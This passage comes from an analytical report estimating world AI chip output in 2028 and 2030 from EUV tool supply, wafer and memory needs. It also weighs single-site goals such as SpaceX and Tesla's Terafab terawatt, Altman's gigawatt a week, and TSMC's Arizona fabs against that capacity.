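ASML has missed such a target before. SemiAnalysis' *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030* reported that ASML aimed to have capacity for 90 EUV tools by 2025, almost twice the number it shipped that year. The current plan has firmer support because customers had ordered nearly all of the 2027 tools by July. Dassen said ASML was preparing for 2028 before it had all the orders.

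### The share left for phones and PCs

Enverus, an energy research firm, also treats EUV tool supply as the binding constraint, but its forecast is far below Patel's ceiling. According to EnergyNow (2026), Enverus expects 25 GW of AI chips in 2030, with a range of 18 to 35 GW. The difference comes mostly from AI's share of the tools. Enverus estimates that AI used 20 to 25% of the world's EUV passes in 2025 and will use about 30% in 2030, with growth coming mainly from new tools.

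The forecast appears to count chip-level power, since it puts production in 2023 at 1.2 GW, and Epoch AI's sales data gives 1.4 GW of chips for 2022 and 2023 combined. On that measure, 25 GW in 2030 looks too low, because TSMC's packaging lines alone should be able to supply 20 to 22 GW a year by the end of 2026.

A 30% share for AI would also leave a surprising number of tools for other chips. If AI uses about a quarter of today's tools, other chips use roughly 210. With 650 tools and a 30% share for AI, they would use 455, more than twice as many, even though phone sales are falling. If other chips still used only 210, AI would use two-thirds of the total.

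The outcome is likely to be in between. Phones are moving to 2 nm processors and ordinary memory is gaining EUV layers, so even flat sales of phones and PCs would require more passes. Half is a reasonable middle value for AI's share. The table shows how the ceiling changes with these assumptions, with power per wafer held at Rubin's level.

| Assumptions for 2030 | IT power | Chips alone |
|---|---|---|
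| Patel's ceiling: 700 tools, all for AI | 200 GW | 128 GW |
| 650 tools, all for AI | 186 GW | 119 GW |
| 650 tools, half for AI | 93 GW | 60 GW |
| Half for AI, tools 25% faster | 116 GW | 74 GW |
| Half for AI, tools 25% faster, 30% more passes per gigawatt | 89 GW | 57 GW |
| The same, but 30% for AI | 54 GW | 34 GW |
| The same, but 70% for AI | 125 GW | 80 GW |
| 70% for AI, tools 50% faster, no extra passes | 195 GW | 125 GW |

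The last row shows that actual output could come close to Patel's ceiling without taking every tool from phones and PCs. This is unlikely, because the whole fleet would have to speed up as much as ASML hopes its best new tools will by 2030, with no increase in EUV layers.

### Could older machines get around the limit?

Factories can also make AI chips without EUV. Machines that use deep-ultraviolet light (DUV) can print a 7 nm chip if they expose the difficult layers several times. ASML plans to make about 130 immersion tools, the more advanced DUV machines, in 2026 and 30% more in 2027.

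Dwarkesh Patel suggested in the interview that 7 nm lines might add another 50 or 100 GW, using a rough figure of 150,000 wafers a month. A wafer holds about 60 dies the size of Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip rated at 400 W. If 70% of the dies work, a year's wafers would make 30 GW of chips, or about 75 GW at facility level. His range is plausible if all those wafers go to AI and the chips have enough memory and packaging.

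In computing capacity, though, 30 GW of A100s equals only about 6 GW of Rubins. The gap would be even larger for big models, because they are spread over several chips and the links between chips are slow. Dylan Patel notes that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, spread one of its models over 160 GPUs. Data moves within a chip at tens of terabytes a second or more, but at only about one terabyte a second between neighboring chips and a tenth of that between racks. Hopper and Blackwell chips come from the same process generation, and Blackwell does raw arithmetic only two or three times as fast. But Patel estimates that Blackwell's output is about 20 times Hopper's for some large models run at high speed.

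China has the strongest reason to take this route because it can't buy EUV tools. Dylan Patel expects it to make its own DUV machines by 2030, perhaps 100 a year, though he calls that number a shot in the dark. He thinks China will also have working EUV tools by then but won't yet be able to make many. Chinese factories could therefore add a good deal to world output in gigawatts but much less to its computing capacity.

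### Why chip supply responds slowly

A fab takes two to three years to build, and a data center takes less than one. A company can therefore decide in 2029 to build a data center for 2030, but a chipmaker has to start building a new fab by about 2027 to supply chips for 2030. Output in 2028 depends almost entirely on fabs that are already standing or under construction.

Production of EUV tools also takes years to expand. Patel describes four main parts, each with its own suppliers. The light source comes from San Diego, the stage that moves the mask comes from Connecticut, and the wafer stage and optics come from Europe. Each tool has about 18 mirrors made of extremely thin layers, and a flaw in one can ruin the image. Zeiss, the German company that makes the optics, needs more than a thousand mirrors for 60 tools. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people there do this work, and new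 staff need long training.

Suppliers also have reason to be cautious, because chipmaking has gone through many booms and busts, and a company that builds too much can be left with an expensive factory and no orders. Patel argues that forecasts shrink as they pass down the supply chain. If OpenAI and Anthropic want a certain number of chips, Nvidia plans for slightly fewer, and some of its suppliers prepare for half. By the time a maker of mirrors or lasers believes the original forecast, it has lost a year or more.

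ASML has responded faster than this account suggests. It is raising output by a third in 2026, and Benzinga reports that Fouquet told investors the company's existing clean rooms have space for both 30% increases. He also said that chipmakers are more willing to order early because they have signed long-term agreements with their own customers. ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September 2026, but the tools made there may come too late to have much effect on chip output in 2030.

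### Past growth and future demand

World output of AI chips, measured in watts, roughly doubled from 2024 to 2025 and will nearly double again in 2026. The next table projects output at several growth rates, starting from 15 GW in 2026, with all figures at chip level.

| Growth per year | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, close to the recent rate | 60 GW | 240 GW |
| 70%, the growth in cloud companies' spending | 43 GW | 125 GW |
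| 45% | 32 GW | 66 GW |
| 25%, the growth in EUV tools | 23 GW | 37 GW |

Output can't keep doubling until 2030 unless the estimated lithography limit is far too low. At that rate, it would reach 120 GW in 2029, about as much as all the world's EUV tools could supply if they made only AI chips. AI chip output has grown faster than the number of tools by taking capacity from phone and PC chips, and that can't continue indefinitely.

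Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants a gigawatt a week, or 52 GW a year. Patel thinks Anthropic and Google each need about as much, and Elon Musk wants to put 100 GW a year into space by 2028 or 2029. Together that is about 256 GW a year. If these figures are for whole facilities, the four would need roughly all the chips that the world's EUV tools could make.

Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic each to have 10 GW by the end of 2027, which is total capacity, not yearly output. AMD's Morales has cited 700 GW by 2030, which also makes sense only as a total, because as yearly output measured at facility level it would be about two and a half times Patel's ceiling. Even as a total, 700 GW looks too high. If output rises steadily to 60 GW of chips in 2030, all the AI chips sold by the end of that year would need about 400 GW of facility power, or about 500 GW if output reaches 80 GW.

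### A range for 2028 and 2030

Output in 2028 will probably be 30 to 45 GW of chips, or roughly 60 to 90 GW at facility level. Chipmakers should have about 425 EUV tools at the end of 2027. If AI gets 40 to 50% of the tools' time and the tools run 10% faster than today, they can supply 34 to 43 GW of chips. The low estimate of 30 GW allows for memory shortages, since the large new DRAM fabs won't open until late 2027 or 2028.

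World output of AI chips in 2030 could be 40 to 80 GW if AI gets about 35 to 70% of EUV passes and faster tools roughly offset the extra layers. The middle value, just under 60 GW, implies growth of about 40% a year from 2026, well below the recent rate.

Memory makers could probably support 60 GW in 2030. The DRAM that buyers want in 2026 would be enough for about 72 GW of chips if AI took all of it. Supplying 60 GW while leaving other buyers as much as they want now would take about 60% more memory, or 13% growth a year. Logic would be harder, because at today's rates 60 GW needs about 430,000 wafers a month of 3 nm logic or its successors for AI alone, more than twice TSMC's total 3 nm capacity at the end of 2026. If chipmakers don't start enough new fabs by 2027, output will be nearer 40 GW, even if ASML delivers all its tools.

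AI's share of EUV passes matters more than any other assumption. Each additional ten percentage points would add about 11 GW of chips in 2030, nearly as much as the world made in 2026. That share will depend largely on how much more AI companies are willing to pay for wafers and memory than makers of phones, PCs and ordinary servers are.

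## What output has been promised for single sites?

The largest output promised for a single site is Terafab's one terawatt (1,000 GW) of chips a year, which SpaceX calls a long-term goal without giving a date. Construction began in December 2026, but neither SpaceX nor its partner Tesla has published an output figure for the first phase. Sam Altman wants a "factory" to produce 52 GW a year for OpenAI, but he hasn't named a site. TSMC describes its Arizona plans in fabs and dollars, but its wafers there might eventually supply processors for a little over 10 GW of chips a year.

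### The goal Musk announced in March 2026

At Tesla's shareholder meeting in November 2025, Musk said that a "Terafab" would start at 100,000 wafers a month and could eventually make a million. He launched the project on March 21, 2026, in Austin, Texas. He estimated that the world's yearly output of AI chips, about 20 GW, would cover only 2% of his companies' future demand, and he gave the need for chips as his reason for building the factory (Fortune, 2026).

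*What Is Elon Musk's Terafab Project?* (Rodriguez, 2026) attributes the 20 GW to the entire semiconductor industry, but an industry total would also have to include the chips in phones, computers and cars.

Fortune reports that Musk wanted chips for 100 to 200 GW a year of computing on Earth and for a terawatt in space, and that he gave no timeline. The two goals add up to 1.1 to 1.2 TW. Most later statements give one terawatt for the whole project, but Tesla's August announcement gives "over 1 terawatt", which would fit the sum.

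Electrek reports that SpaceX plans one type of chip for Tesla's Optimus robots and vehicles and another for its own computing satellites. Terafab's website lists the AI5 and AI6 for Tesla's products and the D3 for space. Musk wants the space chips to run hotter than chips on Earth, because a satellite's radiators shed more heat when they are hotter and can therefore be smaller.

The plan also puts logic, memory, packaging and testing on one site. Chipmakers normally do this work in separate factories, often in different countries. SpaceX and Tesla expect this to shorten the production cycle, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape*. In March the plan was for two factories in Austin (Manufacturing Dive, 2026), but the large plant has since moved to Grimes County, northwest of Houston.

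### Which power the terawatt measures

SpaceX and Tesla do not appear to have said publicly whether the terawatt covers only the chips or also the equipment around them. The best evidence is SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of the prospectus for its stock-market listing. It describes Terafab's goal as a terawatt of "compute hardware" and defines "compute" to include networking, storage and power systems as well as processors. On that definition, the terawatt includes more than the chips.

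SpaceX also writes that its Colossus data centers around Memphis provide about 1 GW of "compute power", with additional capacity for "data center operations". "Compute power" seems to exclude cooling and the rest of the building, which would make it roughly equivalent to IT power.

The launch figures are consistent with this. SpaceX expects its satellites to carry over 100 kW of compute power per metric ton, so putting 100 GW into orbit each year would mean launching about a million tons. Terafab's website gives a goal of 10 million tons a year, which at 100 kW per ton is one terawatt. The website also lists the solar power needed as "1 TW+", which makes sense if the computing equipment uses a terawatt and the rest of each satellite uses a little more.

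The terawatt therefore most likely means IT power, though this is inferred from scattered figures. If the overhead were the same as in a GB200 rack, the chips alone would account for about 575 GW of it. World output in 2025 was about 13 GW of IT power, so the goal would be 77 times as much. Musk's figure of 50 times probably compares the IT power of Terafab's chips with the facility power of everyone else's. The goal is about 34 to 44 times 2026 output.

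The Earth goal is harder to interpret because the chips in robots and cars aren't housed in data centers. Terafab's website mentions a billion Optimus robots but doesn't give a period. If the factory supplied chips for that many in a year, 100 to 200 GW would allow 100 to 200 W per robot, which would be believable for the robot's computer.

### What the wafer targets would supply

Terafab's output can also be estimated from Musk's wafer targets. A gigawatt of IT power takes 61,000 logic wafers and 170,000 memory wafers, by Dylan Patel's figures for Rubin. Musk didn't say how many of his 100,000 wafers a month would be logic and how many would be memory.

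If all of Terafab's wafers carried logic and the memory came from elsewhere, they would supply about 20 GW of IT power a year, or 13 GW counting only the chips. That is close to the low estimate of world output in 2026. If Terafab also made its own memory in Patel's proportions, as the plan for a single site suggests, the same number of wafers would supply only about 5 GW of IT power, or 3 GW of chips.

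A million wafers a month would supply ten times as much, or 50 to 200 GW of IT power. Even Musk's largest wafer target falls far short of a terawatt at current rates. If all million wafers were logic and all the memory came from outside, the chips from each wafer would still have to use five times as much power as Patel's figures imply for Terafab to reach a terawatt. Chips that use more power per square millimeter would help, but Musk hasn't published a design that shows how much.

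At the March event Musk also spoke of making 100 to 200 billion AI and memory chips a year. That number doesn't fit the wafer target either. A million wafers a month is 12 million a year, so each wafer would have to hold 8,000 to 17,000 chips of 4 to 8 square millimeters each. The processor dies in a Rubin are about a hundred times larger. Either the two numbers are for different versions of the project or at least one is wrong.

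### How the cost changed

Published estimates of Terafab's cost have ranged from $16.8 billion to $119 billion, but they don't all cover the same thing.

| Date | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | $20–25 billion | The plant then planned for Austin |
| May 2026 | $55 billion | The initial phases in Grimes County |
| May 2026 | $119 billion | All phases in Grimes County |
| August 2026 | $16.8 billion | The first phase alone |

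Electrek's *Tesla, SpaceX confirm ‘Terafab’ chip fab site* (2026) presents the August figure as another sign that "the price tag keeps moving". The figure isn't necessarily a cut, because it covers only the first phase, while the $55 billion covered several "initial phases". SpaceX and Tesla say later phases will bring the total "much higher".

The increase between March and May is harder to explain, because the largest published figure grew about fivefold in eight weeks while the terawatt goal stayed the same. The early figure may have covered only a first factory, or the companies may not have worked out the cost when Musk made the announcement.

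### What the companies have committed to

SpaceX's prospectus uses much weaker language than the launch event did. SpaceX describes its agreement with Tesla as a "general framework" for developing the factory. The two companies still have to negotiate each project separately, and the schedules, milestones and spending "have not yet been determined". Tom's Hardware quotes a further warning that neither Tesla nor Intel is obliged to stay in the project. SpaceX also expects to keep buying a "significant portion" of its computing hardware from other suppliers.

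Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings alone are weak evidence of how likely Terafab is to fail. The missing schedule is more informative, because SpaceX was trying to interest investors in its AI business, and a signed contract or a production date would have helped.

Other filings also show few binding promises. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors newsletter, 2026) compared SpaceX's federal, state and county documents. US rules require a company to attach its important contracts to a prospectus, and SpaceX did not attach the framework with Tesla. By early July, Tesla had not named Terafab in any federal securities filing. The applications for state tax breaks list Tesla, SpaceX and xAI, the AI company that SpaceX now owns, as the project's leaders and leave out Intel.

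The only signed agreement that capefearadvisors found is with Grimes County, and it gives SpaceX a break on property taxes. In return, SpaceX is to invest at least $5 billion by the end of 2030, though $4.5 billion would count as meeting the target. That is less than a third of the announced cost of the first phase and about 4% of the full $119 billion. SpaceX can leave for any reason on 30 days' notice. Leaving would have cost about $10 million when capefearadvisors wrote in July. The cost rises as SpaceX builds more, because it would have to repay up to three years of the taxes it had avoided.

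Neither Tesla nor SpaceX depends on Terafab for its next chips. Electrek reports that Samsung already makes Tesla's AI5 in Taylor, Texas, and has a $16.5 billion contract for the AI6. SpaceX's finance chief has said early versions of its computing satellites will carry Nvidia hardware. The companies could therefore delay Terafab without stopping their current products, although SpaceX says its larger plans for computing in orbit need far more chips than it can buy today.

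### The first phase in Grimes County

SpaceX and Tesla announced the site, beside the Gibbons Creek Reservoir, on August 6, 2026. The finished complex is to cover more than 100 million square feet, over five times the floor space of the world's largest building, according to Fortune (2026). Electrek puts it at more than ten times the floor space of TSMC's biggest fabs.

Floor space is a poor guide to output, however. According to capefearadvisors, the county agreement also allows gas-fired power plants and AI facilities on the site. The 100 million square feet is for the completed complex, and the companies haven't said how much of it the first phase will include.

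*Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) lists the investment, 3,000 jobs and a $30 million state grant, but gives no number of wafers, chips or gigawatts and no date for the start of production. Tom's Hardware notes that the companies also haven't said when their combined demand will reach a terawatt a year.

Tax documents provide a rough schedule. An agreement between the state, a local school district and SpaceX's subsidiary lists a construction period from December 1, 2026 to December 31, 2028. In the applications for these tax breaks, the subsidiary also estimated how much taxable property it would have on the site each year. capefearadvisors gives the peak for each of the four phases:

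| Phase | Peak year | Taxable property at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2029 | $10.7 billion |
| 2 | 2032 | $21.8 billion |
| 3 | 2035 | $21.8 billion |
| 4 | 2037 | $17.3 billion |

For the first phase, the schedule lists $40 million of property in 2026, $176 million in 2027 and $4.2 billion in 2028. Texas generally values property as of January 1, so the 2029 peak would fit a plant that receives most of its equipment during 2028. These are values for tax purposes, after depreciation, so they don't show exactly what SpaceX will spend or when.

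Jon Peddie Research expects the plant to open in 2028. If it does, it will probably make few chips that year, because the companies would still be installing much of the equipment. If making a terawatt of chips a year requires all four phases, the plant would reach that output in the late 2030s at the earliest, according to the tax schedule.

The work is on schedule so far. Graves (2026) reported on December 3, in *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance*, that SpaceX had broken ground and filed construction permits, just as the agreed construction period opened.

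Tesla also broke ground in April on a much smaller research fab beside its car factory in Austin. Musk told investors that the fab would cost about $3 billion, make "maybe a few thousand wafers per month" and serve mainly to try out ideas. Even if it made 3,000 logic wafers a month, all for AI chips, a year's output would draw only about 0.6 GW of IT power.

### Who will run the factory

Musk originally planned to use a 2 nm process. After Intel joined in April 2026, he chose Intel's 14A, a newer 1.4 nm-class process. He told investors that month that 14A would probably be "fairly mature" by the time Terafab grew large.

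Jon Peddie Research reports that Intel will license the process and help design the packaging but won't operate the plant. SpaceX and Tesla would have to run it themselves, and neither has made advanced processors. In June Tesla hired Gary Jiang, who had spent 17 years at Intel, to direct the project. According to capefearadvisors, Jiang had managed tool installation and the start of production for 18A, the process that preceded 14A.

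In October, rumors spread that TSMC would take over Terafab. *Musk rejects rumors of TSMC takeover of Terafab* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Musk denied them and Intel reaffirmed its 14A deal. Musk also raised the idea of a cleanroom "sublease", which presumably means TSMC would rent part of the building and run its own production there.

Eight days later, TSMC's C.C. Wei confirmed that the companies were talking. Chen (2026), in *TSMC breaks silence on Musk's Terafab*, calls this TSMC's first public acknowledgment of the talks. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms it is considering Terafab chipmaking expansion with Elon Musk*, Wei said TSMC was considering sites outside Arizona, including Texas, but would take part in Terafab only if it managed the fab.

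Musk wants to keep control of Terafab, so a sublease may be the easiest compromise. TSMC would almost certainly use its own process in any space it ran. A chip designed for Intel's 14A process would have to be redesigned for TSMC's, so a late change of partner could delay the first products. Terafab would also add less to world output if TSMC were involved, because TSMC might otherwise have used the same engineers and machines in Arizona or Taiwan.

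### Altman's gigawatt a week

In a September 2025 blog post, *Abundant Intelligence*, Sam Altman wrote that he wanted OpenAI to create a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week. He expected this to take years and to require innovation in chips, power, buildings and robotics.

The factory Altman describes would produce whole data centers, of which chips are only one part. He didn't say that OpenAI would make the chips itself, and he gave no location or completion date. By "factory" he may therefore mean suppliers and construction crews that together deliver a gigawatt a week.

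A gigawatt of AI infrastructure most naturally means facility power. If so, OpenAI's 52 GW a year would require 21 to 27 GW of chips, depending on how much power the servers and buildings add. That is more than the world will make in 2026. If all the chips were Rubins, OpenAI would need 9 to 12 million a year. Terafab's terawatt would require more than twenty times as much chip power, even if it refers to IT power.

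### TSMC in Arizona

Unlike Terafab, TSMC's Arizona site already produces chips. Its first fab began volume production of 4 nm chips in late 2024. TSMC plans to start 3 nm production in a second fab in 2027 and is building a third for 2 nm and newer processes.

Before this year's increase, TSMC planned to build six fabs for a total of about $165 billion. With the $265 billion now planned, it should be able to build at least ten, at up to $26.5 billion each. Even allowing for the money that goes to packaging and research, the $16.8 billion first phase of Terafab looks small next to TSMC's plans.

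TSMC hasn't stated its Arizona site's output in gigawatts, but it said in 2025 that the site would eventually have about 30% of its capacity at 2 nm and beyond. If TSMC's total capacity at those nodes grew to 300,000 wafers a month, three times what it should have at the end of 2026, Arizona would make 90,000 a month. If all of those wafers went to AI, they would supply logic for about 11 GW of chips a year, or 18 GW of IT power. The site's 3 nm and 4 nm fabs would add to that, but some of the wafers would go to phone and PC chips.

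Arizona's fabs don't make memory, and until TSMC opens its planned packaging plants there, the dies have to be sent elsewhere to be made into finished accelerators. An estimate of 11 GW therefore covers only the processors made in Arizona, whereas Musk promises complete chips from Terafab.

TSMC's Fab 18 in Tainan, Taiwan, may be a better comparison for today. The company made almost all of its 3 nm wafers there in 2025, and at the end of that year the site had capacity for 120,000 to 130,000 a month. If TSMC had used all of that capacity for AI, the site could have supplied processors for 15 or 16 GW of chips a year, about twice what was sold worldwide in 2025.

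The table converts these figures to chip-level power. The wafer-based estimates assume that every wafer goes to AI chips and yields as much chip power as a Rubin wafer.

| Site | Basis | Chips alone, GW per year |
|---|---|---|
| Terafab | Goal of 1 TW, read as IT power | 575 |
| Terafab | 1 million wafers a month | 33–126 |
| Terafab | 100,000 wafers a month | 3–13 |
| OpenAI's "factory" | 1 GW of facility power a week | 21–27 |
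| TSMC Arizona | 90,000 logic wafers a month, an assumed figure | 11 |
| TSMC Fab 18 | 3 nm capacity at the end of 2025 | 15–16 |
| World | Estimated sales in 2026 | 13–17 |

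## Could one site outproduce the rest of the world?

A single site could make more AI chips than the whole world does today, but Terafab's published wafer targets fall far short of a terawatt of chips a year. The largest target, one million wafers a month, would yield about 50 GW of chips a year, measured by IT power. That is roughly twice world output in 2026 and 40 to 80% of what the world will probably make in 2030. The $16.8 billion first phase could supply about 1 to 3 GW of chips a year, counting only their rated power.

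### How many times world output

The table shows 100 GW, 200 GW and 1 TW as multiples of each estimate of world output. Elon Musk wants 100 to 200 GW a year for use on Earth, and Terafab's overall goal is 1 TW a year.

| One site's yearly output | Power counted | Times world output in 2025 | Times 2026 | Times 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 GW | Chips alone | 13 | 6–8 | 1.3–2.5 |
| 100 GW | Facility | 5 | 2.5–3.3 | 0.6–1.3 |
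| 200 GW | Chips alone | 27 | 12–15 | 2.5–5 |
| 200 GW | Facility | 11 | 5–7 | 1.3–2.5 |
| 1 TW | Chips alone | 133 | 59–77 | 13–25 |
| 1 TW | Facility | 53 | 25–33 | 6–13 |

Terafab's terawatt is most likely IT power, which gives ratios between the last two rows: 77 for 2025, 34 to 44 for 2026, and 8 to 16 for 2030.

These ratios treat the site's output as an addition to everyone else's. That is doubtful for a factory working in 2030, because the supply of EUV tools will limit the total, and a tool that goes to Texas can't go to Taiwan or South Korea. Suppose the world makes just under 60 GW of chips that year with half of its 650 EUV tools. One site could then outproduce everyone else by making 30 GW, but it would need more than 160 of those tools, compared with the 110 or so that ASML plans to build in 2028.

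### One million wafers a month

Musk's Terafab told Japanese equipment makers this autumn that it wants to process a million wafers a month at full scale, after 2032, according to a report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei relayed in 金融界's *马斯克Terafab的疯狂计划* (2026). About 700,000 would be for memory and just over 300,000 for logic.

Either the memory or the logic part alone would be among the largest chip operations in the world. *Musk's Terafab reportedly targets memory output on par with Samsung's DRAM capacity* (Hsiao, 2026) compares the memory target with the output of Samsung, the world's largest DRAM maker. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032* makes the same comparison but adds that it holds only if all the memory is DRAM. The logic target is 3.6 million wafers a year, almost as many as the world made at 3 to 5 nm in 2025.

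SiliconANGLE (2026) and Electrek equated a million wafers a month with about 70% of TSMC's output. That comparison is less useful now that the split is known, since TSMC doesn't make DRAM and many of its wafers carry older, cheaper chips.

A gigawatt of IT power takes 61,000 logic wafers and 170,000 DRAM wafers, according to Dylan Patel's figures. If Terafab made 12 million wafers a year, all of them logic, and bought its memory elsewhere, it would supply 197 GW a year. If it made both types in those proportions, it would supply 52 GW. With the reported split between logic and memory, memory would limit output to 49 GW. That 49 GW of IT power corresponds to about 32 GW for the chips alone, or 60 to 70 GW at facility level if all the chips went into data centers on the ground.

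Memory makes up 70% of the reported split and 74% of the recipe's. Chips for cars and robots need much less memory, so the close match suggests that Terafab's planners have mostly data center chips in mind, on Earth or in orbit.

The headline of 华尔街见闻's *SpaceX展望Terafab* pairs a million wafers a month with a terawatt of computing. For both numbers to be right, each logic wafer in the reported split would have to support about 280 kW of IT power. A flawless wafer of Nvidia's Rubin chips would support about 110 kW. Even with perfect yields and no wafers set aside for ordinary processors or switches, Terafab's chips would have to draw more than two and a half times as much power per square millimeter as Rubin chips, with a twentieth of the memory per watt.

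### From a terawatt back to factories

The research firm Bernstein worked backward from a terawatt to the number of factories needed. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Elon Musk's TeraFab* describes the method. Bernstein divided a terawatt by the power of one rack (120 to 600 kW) and multiplied the number of racks by the chips in each. It then calculated the number of wafers from the die sizes, the amount of HBM and the yields. The result was 22.4 million wafers a year for AI processors, 2.7 million for ordinary processors and 15.8 million for HBM.

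Bernstein assumed that a fab processes 50,000 wafers a month and costs $35 billion, and concluded that Terafab would need 142 to 358 fabs. At that price, 142 fabs would cost about $5 trillion and 358 would cost about $12.5 trillion. In the essay *Terafab*, former ASML engineer fernandovd gives Bernstein's range as $5 trillion to $13 trillion, but Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab semiconductor project could cost $5 trillion, Bernstein claims* gives $5 trillion as the cost of "up to 358" fabs.

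Bernstein also estimated at least twice as many fabs as the wafer counts require. Sixty-eight fabs of the size it assumed could process all 41 million wafers, and neither Tom's Hardware article explains the difference.

Tom's Hardware thinks Bernstein got the size of the fabs wrong. A modern logic fab, or one phase of a larger one, processes about 20,000 wafers a month and costs $25 billion to $35 billion. A DRAM fab processes 100,000 to 200,000 wafers a month and costs at least $20 billion. Using the middle of each range, making a terawatt of chips a year would take 105 logic fabs and nine memory fabs, which would cost about $3.3 trillion.

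Tom's Hardware then adjusted for yields of 80% in logic and 70% in HBM, which raised the numbers to 126 and 12. It added hundreds of billions of dollars for packaging and put the total "well north of $4 trillion". The yield adjustment may count some losses twice, because Bernstein had already included yields in its wafer counts.

Either way, the project would be bigger than the existing industry. Bernstein's count for logic wafers alone is 25 million, while TSMC shipped 15 million wafers in 2025, including those for its oldest processes. TSMC took several decades to build its 35 to 50 large fab modules. Tom's Hardware estimates that Terafab would need over 300,000 skilled workers, although its assumption of 1,500 per fab gives about 207,000 for 138 fabs. Even the lower figure is two and a half times TSMC's whole workforce at the end of 2024.

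### Why the wafer counts disagree

Patel's recipe, multiplied by 1,000, gives much larger numbers than Bernstein's.

| Wafers a year for 1 TW | Bernstein | Patel's recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 25 million | 61 million |
| Memory | 16 million (HBM only) | 170 million (all DRAM) |

Different measures of power probably don't explain the gap. Bernstein's count of 22.4 million logic wafers can be reproduced from the top of its range of rack power, 600 kW, which is also the power that fernandovd gives for Nvidia's planned Rubin Ultra rack. A terawatt would run 1.67 million of these racks. Each has 576 processor dies, so they would need 960 million dies. That works out to 43 good dies per wafer, or about 70% of the 60 that fit. Bernstein therefore seems to have counted rack power, which is close to IT power, the measure Patel most likely used.

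The two estimates roughly agree on how many wafers the main processors need, but differ on the rest. The Rubins in a gigawatt of IT power need at most 22,000 wafers for their dies, and Bernstein's figure for Rubin Ultra is 22,400. Bernstein adds 2,700 wafers per gigawatt for ordinary processors, while the recipe leaves about 39,000 for those processors, the switches, the optical links and any extra losses.

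fernandovd's separate estimate, based on Blackwell chips, is close to Bernstein's: 24 million wafers for the AI processors and 25 to 30 million with the other logic. Poor yields on a new chip could account for some of the gap with Patel. If only half the dies worked, Bernstein's count would rise to about 36 million. The remaining 25 million are unexplained, unless networking chips use far more silicon than their share of the power would suggest.

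Bernstein's count of memory wafers is probably much too low. It covers only HBM, which takes about 60% of the recipe's DRAM wafers, so Patel's comparable figure is about 100 million, still more than six times Bernstein's. According to fernandovd, each Rubin Ultra package has four processor dies and eight HBM stacks. The 1.67 million racks would need 1.9 billion stacks, or about 120 from each of Bernstein's memory wafers. But a stack has at least 12 DRAM dies of roughly one square centimeter each, and a 12-inch wafer is about 700 square centimeters, so even a wafer with no defects would yield fewer than 60 stacks.

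Patel's figures imply about 27 stacks per HBM wafer. At that rate, Bernstein's racks would need around 70 million HBM wafers, which removes most of the difference.

A million wafers a month can't supply a terawatt on either set of numbers, so the disagreement matters less for Terafab. The table gives the results in IT power.

| Use of one million wafers a month | Patel's recipe | Bernstein's counts |
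|---|---|---|
| All logic, with memory from elsewhere | 197 GW | 478 GW |
| Logic and memory in matching proportions | 52 GW | 293 GW |
| 300,000 logic and 700,000 memory | 49 GW | 143 GW |

If Bernstein's lower counts are right, the world's other factories could also make more gigawatts from each wafer, so Terafab's share of the world total would change much less than its output.

### How many lithography tools a terawatt needs

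Making a terawatt of AI chips a year would take about 3,500 EUV tools, at 3.5 per gigawatt of IT power. The world will have around 650 in place for 2030's output. ASML would take 32 years to build 3,500 for Terafab at 110 a year, even if it sold to nobody else.

fernandovd arrives at only 430 tools. Patel's calculation takes two billion EUV passes for a terawatt, while fernandovd's takes 700 million, because it uses fewer wafers and only 15 EUV layers on each. fernandovd also uses the tools' rated speed of 220 wafers an hour. At Patel's more realistic 75, 700 million passes would need about 1,200 tools, which is still 11 years of ASML's output.

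Tom's Hardware also counted older lithography machines. It assumed 100 machines per logic fab, or 12,600 for 126 fabs. ASML shipped 179 EUV and immersion machines in 2025, and at that rate it would need 70 years to supply them all. If it increases shipments to roughly 280 a year, as it now plans, it would need 45 years.

The million-wafer target is far less demanding. At Patel's rate, it would require about 180 EUV tools. If Terafab bought them over nine years and ASML made 110 a year, Terafab would take about a fifth of ASML's output. That is a large share for a newcomer, but a customer with enough money could plausibly get it.

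### What could make the target easier

fernandovd expects real gains from putting design, mask making, production, packaging and testing on one campus. Today a company in California may send a design to Taiwan, wait while the test wafers go to Malaysia for assembly, and start again if a mask needs changing. On one campus, that process might take weeks instead of months.

Faster feedback should raise yields, but not by enough to reach a terawatt with a million wafers. If every processor die worked, instead of 70%, Terafab would need about 30% fewer processor wafers. The million-wafer target falls short of a terawatt by a factor of 20 on Patel's numbers and seven on Bernstein's. A shorter production cycle also gets the first chips out sooner, but it doesn't change how many wafers the tools can print in a year.

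Most new chipmakers have to persuade other companies to buy from an untested factory. Terafab would sell to Tesla and SpaceX, which say they will need all of its output. Dezeen's *Elon Musk reveals plans for world’s largest building* quotes a SpaceX statement that puts the two companies' combined demand at more than a terawatt.

Musk's AI companies have enough near-term demand to fill a first factory. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* reports that they want 13 GW of computing capacity by the end of 2027. But that figure is a total for everything installed, and an output of a terawatt a year would add 77 times as much annually.

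Longer-term demand depends on other plans that are just as ambitious. Musk has suggested that the world could eventually build 1 to 10 billion humanoid robots a year, according to EVwire. If each robot's computer drew 100 to 200 W, a terawatt of chips a year would supply 5 to 10 billion robots, roughly one for every person on Earth. Musk's figure for orbit is 10 million tons of satellites a year. If each Starship rocket carried 100 tons, SpaceX would have to launch one about every five minutes.

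Someone would also have to pay for the computers. Chase Lochmiller, chief executive of the data center company Crusoe, estimates that a complete AI data center with its own power plant costs $59 million per megawatt, according to fernandovd. At that price, a terawatt a year would cost $59 trillion, more than half of the world's yearly economic output. Satellites would have different costs, but they would need to be many times cheaper to change the conclusion.

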